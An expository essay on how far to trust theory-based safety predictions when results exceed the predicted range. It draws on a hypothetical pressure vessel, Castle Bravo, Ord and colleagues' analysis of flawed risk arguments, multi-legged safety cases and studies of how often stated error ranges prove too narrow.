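# How far to trust theory-based safety predictions when results exceed the expected range

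## What a safety prediction is and what it means to exceed it

A safety prediction uses a theory or model to estimate how large a hazardous quantity will be or how probable a harm is. Engineers predict the peak pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit before the reactor starts. Weapon designers predict a bomb's yield before deciding how far away observers should stand, and physicists have estimated the chance that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Regulators and managers rely on such predictions when they approve the work. They often have little other evidence, because testing the system directly would mean running it to see whether it causes the harm they fear.

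Sometimes the measured value falls outside the predicted range. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how scientific risk estimates fail, gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The harm made it clear, without any theory, that something had gone wrong, but results that fall outside the range and hurt no one are harder to interpret.

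In an invented example, a chemical plant runs a reaction in a sealed steel vessel. The engineers predict that the gas pressure will reach 40 units, plus or minus 5. They have agreed to stop and report if it reaches 55. The builders have shown that the vessel withstands 100. On the first run the gauge reads 60, and nothing breaks.

### The safety case and the prediction inside it

Before that run, somebody had to argue that it was safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), which is guidance for Ministry of Defence projects, quotes a British defence standard that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British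 nuclear industry in 1965.

For the vessel, the claim is that it will not burst when staff run a standard batch. The evidence includes the builders' pressure test and a chemical analysis of the ingredients. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that, given how much gas the ingredients give off and how hot it gets, the pressure will peak near 40, and the vessel can hold 100. This argument depends on assumptions, some of which nobody may have written down: the batch is the standard size, the steel has not corroded, and no other source of gas is present.

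The prediction is the step in the argument from facts about ingredients to a conclusion about bursting. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, expects a similar step in safety cases for real plants. Depending on the facility's complexity, an adequate safety case is likely to rest on calculations, using methods the operator should validate beforehand. Leaving the step out is a recognised fault. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published sketch of a safety case for an AI system in which the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough.

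Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add a rule about the burden of proof: the reader should take the system to be unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. They also want the case to be about outcomes, and following the design code does not establish that the vessel will hold. Their example of a safety objective is that an advanced AI system should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That objective also calls for a safety prediction, but the prediction is of a probability, so no single gauge reading could contradict it the way a reading of 60 contradicts a prediction of 40. A safety case does not guarantee much by itself. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics accuse safety cases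 of giving false assurance.

### Stated range, trigger level and design limit

The vessel has three numbers attached to it, and people confuse them easily because all three are in the same units.

The stated range, 35 to 45, is where the predictors said beforehand that the result would fall, based on what they believed about the reaction. The design limit, 100, is the highest pressure that the builders designed the steel vessel to withstand, or showed that it could withstand. The trigger level, 55, is the value at which people have decided in advance that they must stop, report or reassess, whatever they think on the day.

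Regulators make similar distinctions using different terms. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* reserves "limit" for a value that must not be exceeded, and tells writers to use another term for a value that only prompts a closer look or a report. One such term is "investigation level", a value that calls for an investigation when it is reached or exceeded. The American rule on reactor licences, in the eCFR's *Technical specifications*, puts safety limits on the variables that protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. It also requires automatic devices set to act early enough to correct an abnormal situation before the variable reaches its limit. The vessel's trigger is set at 55 for a similar reason. A trigger at 46 would keep stopping the plant because of ordinary scatter, while one at 95 would leave the staff almost no time to act.

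Each bound can give way without the next one doing so, as a few possible readings show.

| Reading | Stated range (35–45) | Trigger level (55) | Design limit (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | outside, on the low side | not reached | not reached |
| 43 | inside | not reached | not reached |
| 50 | exceedance | not reached | not reached |
| 60 | exceedance | passed | not reached |
| 104 | exceedance | passed | passed |

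An exceedance is a measured result outside the stated range on the side that matters for safety. A reading of 30 is therefore not an exceedance, but it is still a failed prediction and could be bad news, since half the ingredients may be left unreacted in the vessel. A reading of 50 is an exceedance that misses the prediction by twice the error the engineers allowed, yet no rule requires anyone to respond to it.

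At 60 three things are true at once, and each supports a different conclusion.

The prediction has failed. How much that matters depends on what "plus or minus 5" means, which engineers do not always spell out. Suppose it was a 90% range and errors follow the usual bell curve. Then about one run in twenty should read above 45 even if the model is perfect, so a reading of 46 is not alarming. A reading of 60 would occur less than once in a billion runs, so a faulty gauge or a fault in the reasoning that produced the 40 is a more likely explanation than bad luck. Until someone finds out which it was, the model's other outputs deserve less trust as well.

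The trigger has been passed, so the staff stop and report even if the most senior engineer is sure that the vessel is fine. Passing the trigger does not show whether the engineer is right. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the eCFR rule requires the operator to shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the matter and record the cause. The operator may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it. In this rule the outer bound is itself a trigger and carries the heaviest duties. All of these duties depend on the measured value, not on how far it lies from anyone's prediction.

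The intact vessel shows only that it withstood 60 units once. The margin is the distance between the expected value and the value at which harm begins. If harm begins at the design limit of 100, the engineers would have calculated a margin of 60 units before the run, when they expected a pressure of 40. If they now expect 60, the margin is 40. That may be plenty for another standard batch, but suppose the plant plans to run a double batch next month. If pressure rises in proportion to batch size, the original model gives 80, which is below the limit, while scaling up from the gauge reading gives 120, which is above it.

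The safety case's only claim was that the vessel would not burst, and that claim held. But the engineers believed it because they had calculated a pressure of 40 and stated how wrong that figure could be, and the run showed that both were wrong. They now have no tested basis for saying whether the vessel is safe for the next run.

The design limit may not be independent of the analysis either. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the plant's specifications set the limit at 1,325. The IAEA calls a limit based on a model a "derived limit". If the vessel's builders pressurized it to 100 and confirmed that it held, that limit doesn't depend on the chemists' analysis. But the same mistake could have made both the limit and the chemists' prediction wrong if the builders calculated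 the limit instead.

### Theory, model, parameter and calculation

When a prediction fails, the error can be in the theory, the model or the calculations, the three parts into which Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument. Theory is the general background of a field, including its established laws, accepted assumptions and working practices. Researchers build a model by applying theory to a particular system and choosing what to include. Parameters are the numbers that go into the model, such as a mass or a temperature, and Ord and colleagues count errors in them as modelling errors. The calculations work out what the model implies.

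Any of these could have produced the same reading in the vessel. The engineers' model multiplies the amount of gas by its absolute temperature and the appropriate constant, then divides by the vessel's volume.

A theory error would be a reaction unknown to chemistry. For example, two ingredients that are inert towards each other according to every textbook might react under pressure and produce 50% more gas than predicted. Checking the textbooks more carefully would not have revealed the error. Ord and colleagues give the historical example of Lord Kelvin, who estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

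If chemists do know the reaction, but the engineers left it out because they thought it negligible, the error is in the model. Castle Bravo is an example. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

A parameter error is a wrong number in a correct equation. The engineers used a peak temperature of 400 kelvin, taken from a handbook entry for a purer grade of the ingredient, but the gas reached 600 kelvin. The pressure was higher in the same proportion, 60 instead of the predicted 40.

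The calculation error is the most embarrassing. Suppose a reaction gives off three gases, each contributing 20 units, but the spreadsheet formula adds only two of the three rows, so it predicts 40 units instead of 60. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a similar mistake, in which one program produced output in imperial units and the program receiving it expected metric.

The gauge reads 60 in all four cases, but the errors have different consequences. The spreadsheet error takes a minute to correct, and the corrected model then predicts 60, as observed. A wrong temperature also puts the design limit in doubt, because steel weakens as it heats, and a vessel that holds 100 at 400 kelvin may not hold 100 at 600. If there is an unknown reaction, the engineers can't even predict how the pressure will grow with the size of the batch.

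Two routine checks catch different members of this family. In the IAEA's terms, model verification checks whether the computer program correctly implements the intended model, and it would have found the missing row. Model validation compares predictions with observations of the real system, so the reading of 60 is an unfavourable validation result. Validation is not always possible. Engineers who model a nuclear waste repository over very long periods cannot run the whole system and observe the result, and as the IAEA puts it, models "cannot be 'validated' for that which cannot be observed". They rely instead on outside review, tests of the separate processes and comparison with similar rocks.

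Ord and colleagues require a theory or model to be adequate, not true in every detail. It is adequate if it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the purpose requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons. Argument failure means that the theory, model or calculation behind a safety prediction is inadequate for its purpose. An exceedance is evidence of argument failure, sometimes strong evidence, but not proof, because gauges break and even a well-calculated range is sometimes exceeded.

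### Exceedances, accidents, near misses and unfamiliar results

An accident, in the ordinary sense, is an unintended event that does harm. Castle Bravo was both an exceedance and an accident. The vessel at 60 is an exceedance but not an accident. If a crane had dropped the vessel on somebody after a run that read 41, that would have been an accident without an exceedance. The IAEA's definition is broader and includes unintended events whose potential consequences are more than negligible, so an official report may use "accident" for an event that did no harm.

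A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Whether the run at 60 was a near miss depends on facts that the gauge does not record. Suppose the plant had planned a double batch for that day and ran a standard one only because a delivery came late. On the simple scaling, the double batch would have reached 120. Only the late delivery would have kept the vessel within its design limit, so the run would be a near miss even though the gauge still read 60.

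An unfamiliar result is not necessarily an exceedance. Engineers on the American Space Shuttle called a reading "out of family" when it lay outside earlier experience, whereas an exceedance is judged against a prediction. If the first run had read 43, it might have been the highest pressure this reaction had ever produced in the plant, yet it would have been just what the engineers expected. Likewise, after ten runs at 60, everyone at the plant will find 60 normal, but it will still exceed the only prediction they have until somebody works out why the gas behaves as it does and issues a new one.

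The engineers have a stopped plant, an undamaged vessel and a model that was wrong by half. They have to decide how far to trust the prediction, including the parts this run did not test. That depends partly on how likely the argument behind it is to be flawed. They also have to decide how much a reading of 60 should change their estimate for the next batch and their confidence in that estimate. If they restart the plant, they have to decide when to check again: once, on a fixed schedule, whenever the gauge passes 55, or continuously.

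## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

The plant's engineers found the flaw in their argument because they could run a batch and read a gauge. People who assess rare catastrophes can't test their arguments this way. If experts put the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a century without one would do almost nothing to rule out a true chance of one in a million. Anyone who relies on the estimate has to judge how likely the reasoning behind it is to contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues argue in a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Risk Research* that when the estimate is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate.

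### From the reported probability to the one that matters

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's theory, model and calculations are all correct. An argument can include an alternative to one of its parts in case that part is wrong, but no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. The figure is therefore P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) given that the argument is sound (A).

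Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. The laws of probability connect the two, with ¬A standing for "the argument is not sound":

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Nobody can dispute the formula, only the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues claim that P(¬A), the chance of a flaw, is usually much larger than one in a billion, because a billion arguments that all looked watertight would probably include many with hidden flaws. They also claim that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe may be much more likely than the report suggests.

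In their worked example, both of these unknowns are one in a thousand. The first half of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second half is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Even if a report called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million, because setting P(X|A) to zero doesn't change the second half of the formula.

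For most everyday risks the correction is too small to matter. If the second half of the formula comes to one in 100,000, it raises a reported risk of 10% to only 10.001%, but it doubles a reported risk of 0.001%. The stakes matter too. Ord and colleagues think an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves more analysis, but not the same extra chance of a house fire.

### How often arguments fail

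Ord and colleagues estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, by dividing the argument into theory, model and calculation. All three must be good enough, so they multiply the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. They treat the calculations as independent of the other two parts, because people can do a sum correctly or incorrectly whatever model it belongs to. The model, however, depends on the theory. For example, Kelvin could hardly have included radioactive heating in his model of the Earth before physicists knew about radioactivity.

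In an invented example, an analyst is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.5% sure of the calculations. Multiplying these gives 98.4%, which leaves a 1.6% chance of a flaw, most of it from the model. Another year spent confirming the theory would barely reduce that chance.

The more steps a safety argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in one analysis of collider safety. A one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3%, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to bound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where the argument depends on every claim being true. The paper conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for single claims, and harder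 still for the argument as a whole.

Ord and colleagues take their error rates from other fields. One source is the rate at which journals retract, or withdraw, published papers. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be wrong without being retracted.

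The other source is hospital studies, in which between 1.2% and 31% of drug administrations involved an error in the chart, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of those errors were wrong doses, so staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check, though not many orders of magnitude better. They estimate a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

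These rates may not transfer to expert risk reports. Neither comes from such reports, and all the figures date from 2008 or earlier. Biomedical papers depend on experiments and samples that a report on particle physics doesn't use, and some retractions are for misconduct (62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors). A wrong dose can come from bad handwriting as well as bad arithmetic. These differences suggest that risk reports contain fewer errors. But one in a thousand is the rate for a single simple calculation, and a report contains many calculations. Ord and colleagues also point out that someone who hopes to show that a project is safe, or that it is dangerous, is likely to bias the model toward that answer.

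Most errors also leave the conclusion intact. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results, but these were largely rounding and transcription errors, which few readers would consider grounds for abandoning a safety case. The closest thing to direct evidence in Ord and colleagues' paper is a collider safety assessment that had been in use for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its reasoning. Their corrected bound on the risk was lower than the original, so the flaw gave no reason to think the collider was unsafe.

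A single case can't show how often safety arguments are wrong. One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for a long report, though the true rate may be higher. Engineering also relies on judgement. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important in safety claims about software, because certainty is rarely available.

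### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a safety argument should raise the risk estimate when that estimate is tiny. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, a flaw in its argument can have overstated the risk by at most one in a billion, but could have understated it by almost any amount. They accept that for risks in general, a flaw could make the true risk lower as well as higher, so doubt about the argument should leave the estimate unchanged.

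The same lopsidedness occurs in engineering, with much larger probabilities. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe an assessor who thinks that a safety system will most likely fail 0.3% of the times it is needed, but is unsure. They represent this belief with a skewed curve, because a failure rate can't fall below zero but can be much higher than expected. With their widest curve, the average failure rate is 1%, over three times the most likely value. Safety assessors already make a rough correction of this kind. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, assessors weakened the claimed reliability of the protection system by a factor of ten because they had doubts about how its software had been developed.

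A second objection is that the argument rules out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so if any chance of a flaw in a safety argument is unacceptable when the possible loss is vast, nobody may drop a pencil. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) links this to Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threat outweighs any degree of disbelief, and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection for acts like dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel.

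That works for pencils. It also means that the possibility of error doesn't justify the correction unless there is some reason to think that acting is more dangerous than not acting. Somebody has described a mechanism by which a collider or an altered virus could cause harm, so the possible losses from acting and not acting don't cancel. How much weight an unlikely mechanism should get is still a matter of judgement. A bad estimate of P(X|¬A) would be enough to make the method give wrong conclusions, so Ord and colleagues go too far when they say that only a flaw in decision theory could do this.

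They acknowledge that their argument also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the reported risk of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right. The weighted average is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure. So even serious doubt about their method lowers the corrected figure only tenfold. However, this calculation takes the corrected figure as given, and that figure depends on the least certain number in the formula.

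### The risk if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues call P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and concede that we have very little idea what value to give it for colliders. The overall risk estimate is very sensitive to this value. The table holds the reported probability fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

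| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| certain | about one in a thousand |
| one in ten | about one in ten thousand |
| one in a thousand | about one in a million |
| one in a million | about two in a billion |
| one in a billion | one in a billion |

Two readers who agree about everything else can reach estimates that differ by a factor of a million. The worked example's figure of one in a million is one row among many, and the example gives no reason to prefer it to the rows near it.

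One proposal is that if a safety argument is wrong, you should fall back on whatever you believed before you heard it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a blog post, uses the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of losing at one in a billion. If the model is broken, your estimate returns to roughly 50%, because that is what you would have said without it. An argument you trust 99% can therefore lower your estimate of a danger by a factor of about a hundred at most, however small the number it produces. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a chance below one in 10^40 for a disaster at a collider. By this reasoning, a reader who trusts the argument behind that figure 99% should still cut their earlier estimate only about a hundredfold.

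This proposal also explains why lotteries are an exception. The chance that a given ticket wins a lottery with a billion players is about one in a billion, because even a rigged draw is no more likely to favor that ticket than any other. But the proposal works best where people have a sensible starting estimate, as they do for an election with two main candidates and a long record of earlier elections. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a reader who starts at one in a thousand will still disagree with one who starts at one in a billion.

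The cautious alternative is to assume that the system is certain to fail if the safety claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues apply this assumption to safety systems in which an expert claims that the probability of failure is below y but sees a probability x that the claim is wrong. The probability of failure is then at most x + y − xy, or roughly x + y when both are small. An expert who needs to show a failure probability below one in 1,000, and who claims one in 10,000 to leave some margin, must be 99.91% confident in that stronger claim. For a target of one in 100,000, the confidence must exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

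Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety function after a presentation, further information and a group discussion. Three doubted it enough to give it a very high failure rate. The other nine, as a group, were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in a hundred demands. Under the worst-case rule, that confidence supports a claim of only about one failure in nine demands. A regulator who applied the rule to every possible catastrophe would approve almost nothing, since any argument with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would count as a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Bloomfield and colleagues mention milder assumptions, such as certainty that the estimate is wrong by at most a factor of 100, but consider them harder to defend.

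Splitting ¬A into the different ways the argument could be wrong can help. In the vessel example, a missing row in the spreadsheet and a reaction unknown to chemistry are both flaws, but they don't make a burst equally likely. *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) considers scientific theories that are improbable but predict a catastrophe with high probability. If one such theory has a one in ten thousand chance of being true when the main argument fails, and makes the catastrophe nearly certain, then P(X|¬A) is at least about one in ten thousand. Setting an upper bound would require listing every theory that might be true, including those nobody has thought of.

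Splitting ¬A up also guards against using different definitions of "flawed" when estimating P(¬A) and P(X|¬A). If the term includes every rounding error, P(¬A) is high and P(X|¬A) is low, because flaws are common but very few of them matter. A narrower definition, which counts only flaws that mean the conclusion no longer follows, makes P(¬A) lower and P(X|¬A) higher. An analyst who takes P(¬A) from the broad definition and P(X|¬A) from the narrow one will overstate the risk.

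Ord and colleagues also calculate how small P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the project to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, and the safety argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. P(X|¬A) would then have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument. The people making the safety claim therefore have to supply that argument, and somebody still has to assess it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends working with such rough numbers, arguing that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management and that doing nothing is also a choice.

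The formula therefore gives a strong reason not to act on a reported probability of one in a billion when a single argument supports it. But it can't be used to calculate a replacement unless someone has separate grounds for estimating P(X|¬A), and for most catastrophes those grounds are weak.

### Adding a second argument

Because P(X|¬A) is so hard to estimate, it makes sense to reduce P(¬A), the probability it is multiplied by. One way is to find a second argument for the same conclusion, so that safety no longer depends on the first. The engineers could run a hundredth of a batch in a small laboratory vessel, measure the gas it gives off and scale that figure up to a full batch. An error in the spreadsheet would not affect this trial.

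Suppose two safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, meaning that a flaw in one argument makes a flaw in the other no more likely, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each argument's flaws are shared. For example, the laboratory trial and the chemists' calculation might both be based on a pure ingredient, while the plant receives a cheaper grade. The chance of a shared flaw, which would defeat both arguments, is then one in ten thousand. Flaws that are not shared add less than one in a million, so a double failure is about a hundred times more likely than it would be for independent arguments. Even if only one flaw in a thousand is shared, the chance of a double failure doubles from one in a million to two in a million. A third argument that relies on the same assumption about the ingredient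 would barely help.

In Ord and colleagues' example, two independent arguments would reduce the overall risk from one in a million to about two in a billion, if P(X|¬A) stays at one in a thousand. If the arguments shared a tenth of their flaws, the risk would be about one in ten million. Both figures may be too low, because a world in which two good arguments fail is probably stranger than one in which a single argument fails, and the catastrophe may be more likely in that world.

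Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to make a second check more independent. Researchers can have other people repeat the calculations, apply other theories and models to the same risk, or set up a "red team" to try to demonstrate a danger and a "blue team" to try to assess it objectively, with each criticising the other in turn. Ord and colleagues think such methods could in many cases cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. By the arithmetic above, that would require the two arguments to share far less than a tenth of their flaws, since sharing a tenth cuts the chance of error only tenfold. People who trained on the same textbooks and use the same software may well share more than a tenth.

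Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert's beliefs about a software safety system that is supposed to fail less than once in a thousand demands. One argument, or "leg", is that the system has passed 4,602 tests without a failure. This leg depends on the oracle, the person or program that decides whether each test result was correct. The other leg is a formal check that the software meets its specification, and it depends on the specification being right. Somebody who misunderstands what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

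In one of their examples, the expert has a 12% doubt about the claim after either leg alone and a 4.5% doubt after both, whereas multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. Under the model's assumptions, if the oracle and the specification are both wrong, the software will pass everything regardless of its quality. The expert then learns nothing from either success and is left with their earlier opinion of the system, which is the problem of P(X|¬A) again.

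The example is also favourable. The expert gives the specification a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong 17.5% of the time, but in the example it is only 10%. Littlewood and Wright call the association positive, but by their own numbers it is negative. In another of their examples, the errors do tend to occur together. The specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and both are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The doubt there is 12% after the formal check alone, 7.4% after the tests alone and 6.2% after both, so adding the formal check to the tests reduces the doubt very little.

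Adding a second leg to a safety argument can even lower confidence. In one case, the expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful formal check alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%. In this model, any software will pass a check against a wrong specification, so a successful check makes the expert more suspicious of the specification. Because bad specifications tend to go with bad test oracles and bad software, the expert also becomes more suspicious of the tests.

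Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs needed to produce this result look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold them. Their more ordinary examples are enough to show that doubts should not be multiplied routinely. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby instead choose how to combine confidence based on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are. An assessor who follows them has to ask what the two arguments have in common before giving the second any credit.

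## How often stated error ranges prove too narrow

Retracted papers and hospital charts are indirect evidence of how often safety predictions fail. Stated error ranges are easier to check, because anyone can count how often later results fell outside them. Several researchers have done this for thousands of measurements and forecasts, though most were unrelated to safety.

### What a range promises

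Forecasters are well calibrated when their ranges contain the true value as often as they claim. About 95 of a hundred 95% ranges should contain it, so thirty misses would be evidence of bad calibration, but five would not.

Scientists usually state uncertainty as a standard deviation, or sigma, which measures how widely errors spread. If the errors follow a normal (bell) curve, about 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value, about 95% within two, and all but about 6 in 10 million within five.

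If the vessel engineers' "plus or minus 5" was a 90% range, their standard deviation was about 3, and the reading of 60 was 6.6 standard deviations too high. Under a normal curve, the chance of a reading that high is less than one in a billion. But the normal curve suits errors that come from many small, unrelated causes, such as slight differences in mixing from batch to batch. A systematic error, such as a wrong temperature copied from a handbook, doesn't fit that curve because it shifts the prediction in the same direction for every batch.

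### Old measurements against new ones

Physical constants are a good test of calibration because their true values stay the same while instruments improve. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as people do in psychological studies of overconfidence.

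*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports a "surprise index", the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. Under a normal distribution this share would be 2%, but it was actually between about 10% and 40%. The paper cites similar results from psychology, where people are asked for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time and the truth typically lies outside 20–45% of them.

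Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one, which he treated as the true value. He kept a pair only if the new uncertainty was at most about a quarter of the old one. For example, the recommended value for the electron's mass in 1961 was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV. The 1990 value was 0.510999 MeV, which is higher by 3.3 times the old standard deviation.

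He had 340 such pairs: 79 from particle physics, 185 for the magnetism of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering. Depending on the data set, between 15% and 30% of the old values were wrong by more than two standard deviations, compared with the 5% expected under a normal distribution. About 5% were wrong by more than four, roughly 700 times the expected share.

For safety purposes, these rates are probably underestimates. Shlyakhter dropped every pair of measurements that differed by ten standard deviations or more, to exclude old measurements with major mistakes. This makes sense in a study of ordinary error, but a safety reviewer cares most about the major mistakes.

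One of his data sets comes from a hazardous site, a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio. Lawyers preparing for litigation had asked for repeat measurements of uranium in the soil around the plant. About 200 pairs of old and new readings showed much the same pattern of error as the physics data.

### Heavy tails

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest of these studies, covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The measurements come from medical trials, particle physics, nuclear physics and interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same thing without knowing each other's results. The study includes only quantities with at least five independent measurements, and it keeps results that their authors later withdrew or corrected.

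Bailey didn't need to know the true values, because he compared the measurements with each other. For each pair, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Suppose one laboratory measures 40 ± 3 and another measures 52 ± 4, where 3 and 4 are standard deviations. The results differ by 12 and their combined uncertainty is 5, so z, the difference divided by the combined uncertainty, is 2.4. If all the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed the normal curve, z would exceed 5 in fewer than one pair in a million. z exceeded 5 in about 20,000 pairs per million in Bailey's medical data and about 120,000 per million in the interlaboratory data.

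| Source of the measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 | z that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve (expected) | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 |

Data like these have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error falls slowly as the error gets larger. In the nuclear data, a ten-sigma error is less than four times rarer than a five-sigma error, whereas under the normal curve it would be tens of quadrillions of times rarer. Hanson (2007), in *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*, found a similar heavy-tailed pattern in 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles.

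A few ranges that are far too narrow are enough to produce a heavy tail of errors. Suppose nine researchers in ten state their standard deviation correctly, but the tenth overlooks something, so the true value is five times larger. The tenth researcher's result will miss by more than five stated standard deviations about a third of the time, so about 3% of all results will miss by that much. Shlyakhter derives his curve in a similar way, by assuming that experts understate their standard deviations by varying amounts.

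Researchers can overlook both trivial mistakes and very obscure sources of error. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 units, plus or minus 0.82, when the true value was about 31. At the LEP collider near Geneva, electric current leaking from a railway line disturbed measurements of a particle's mass, and nobody suspected trains for the first five years. Researchers do check their work, and they are more likely to catch larger errors. But Bailey argues that few of these checks are truly independent, since they usually rely on the same people, instruments and theory.

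Bailey also finds that researchers judge the usual size of their errors fairly well but underestimate how often very large errors occur. The engineers could therefore be right that their predictions are typically within 5 units or so, but they still couldn't reliably use that figure to calculate the chance of a reading of 60. Bailey estimated the scatter of single measurements as well as pairs. If the engineers' predictions erred as single measurements in medicine and physics do, roughly one prediction in 200 would be as far below the true pressure as theirs was. That is far more often than one in a billion, but the reading could still be a sign that something is wrong, because overlooked mistakes cause a large share of very large errors.

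Heavy tails can be reduced. Bailey found much lighter tails when he looked only at measurements of physical standards, such as lengths and masses, by six leading national laboratories. He puts the rate of five-sigma errors in work of this quality at about 0.1%, which is still a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. He credits shared methods and regular comparisons for the lighter tails. But the same six laboratories did no better than others at chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

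Measurements can agree with each other and all be wrong. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one physicists accept today. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than results published far apart, which suggests that researchers share expectations or methods. He therefore treats his figures as lower bounds.

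### Forecasts

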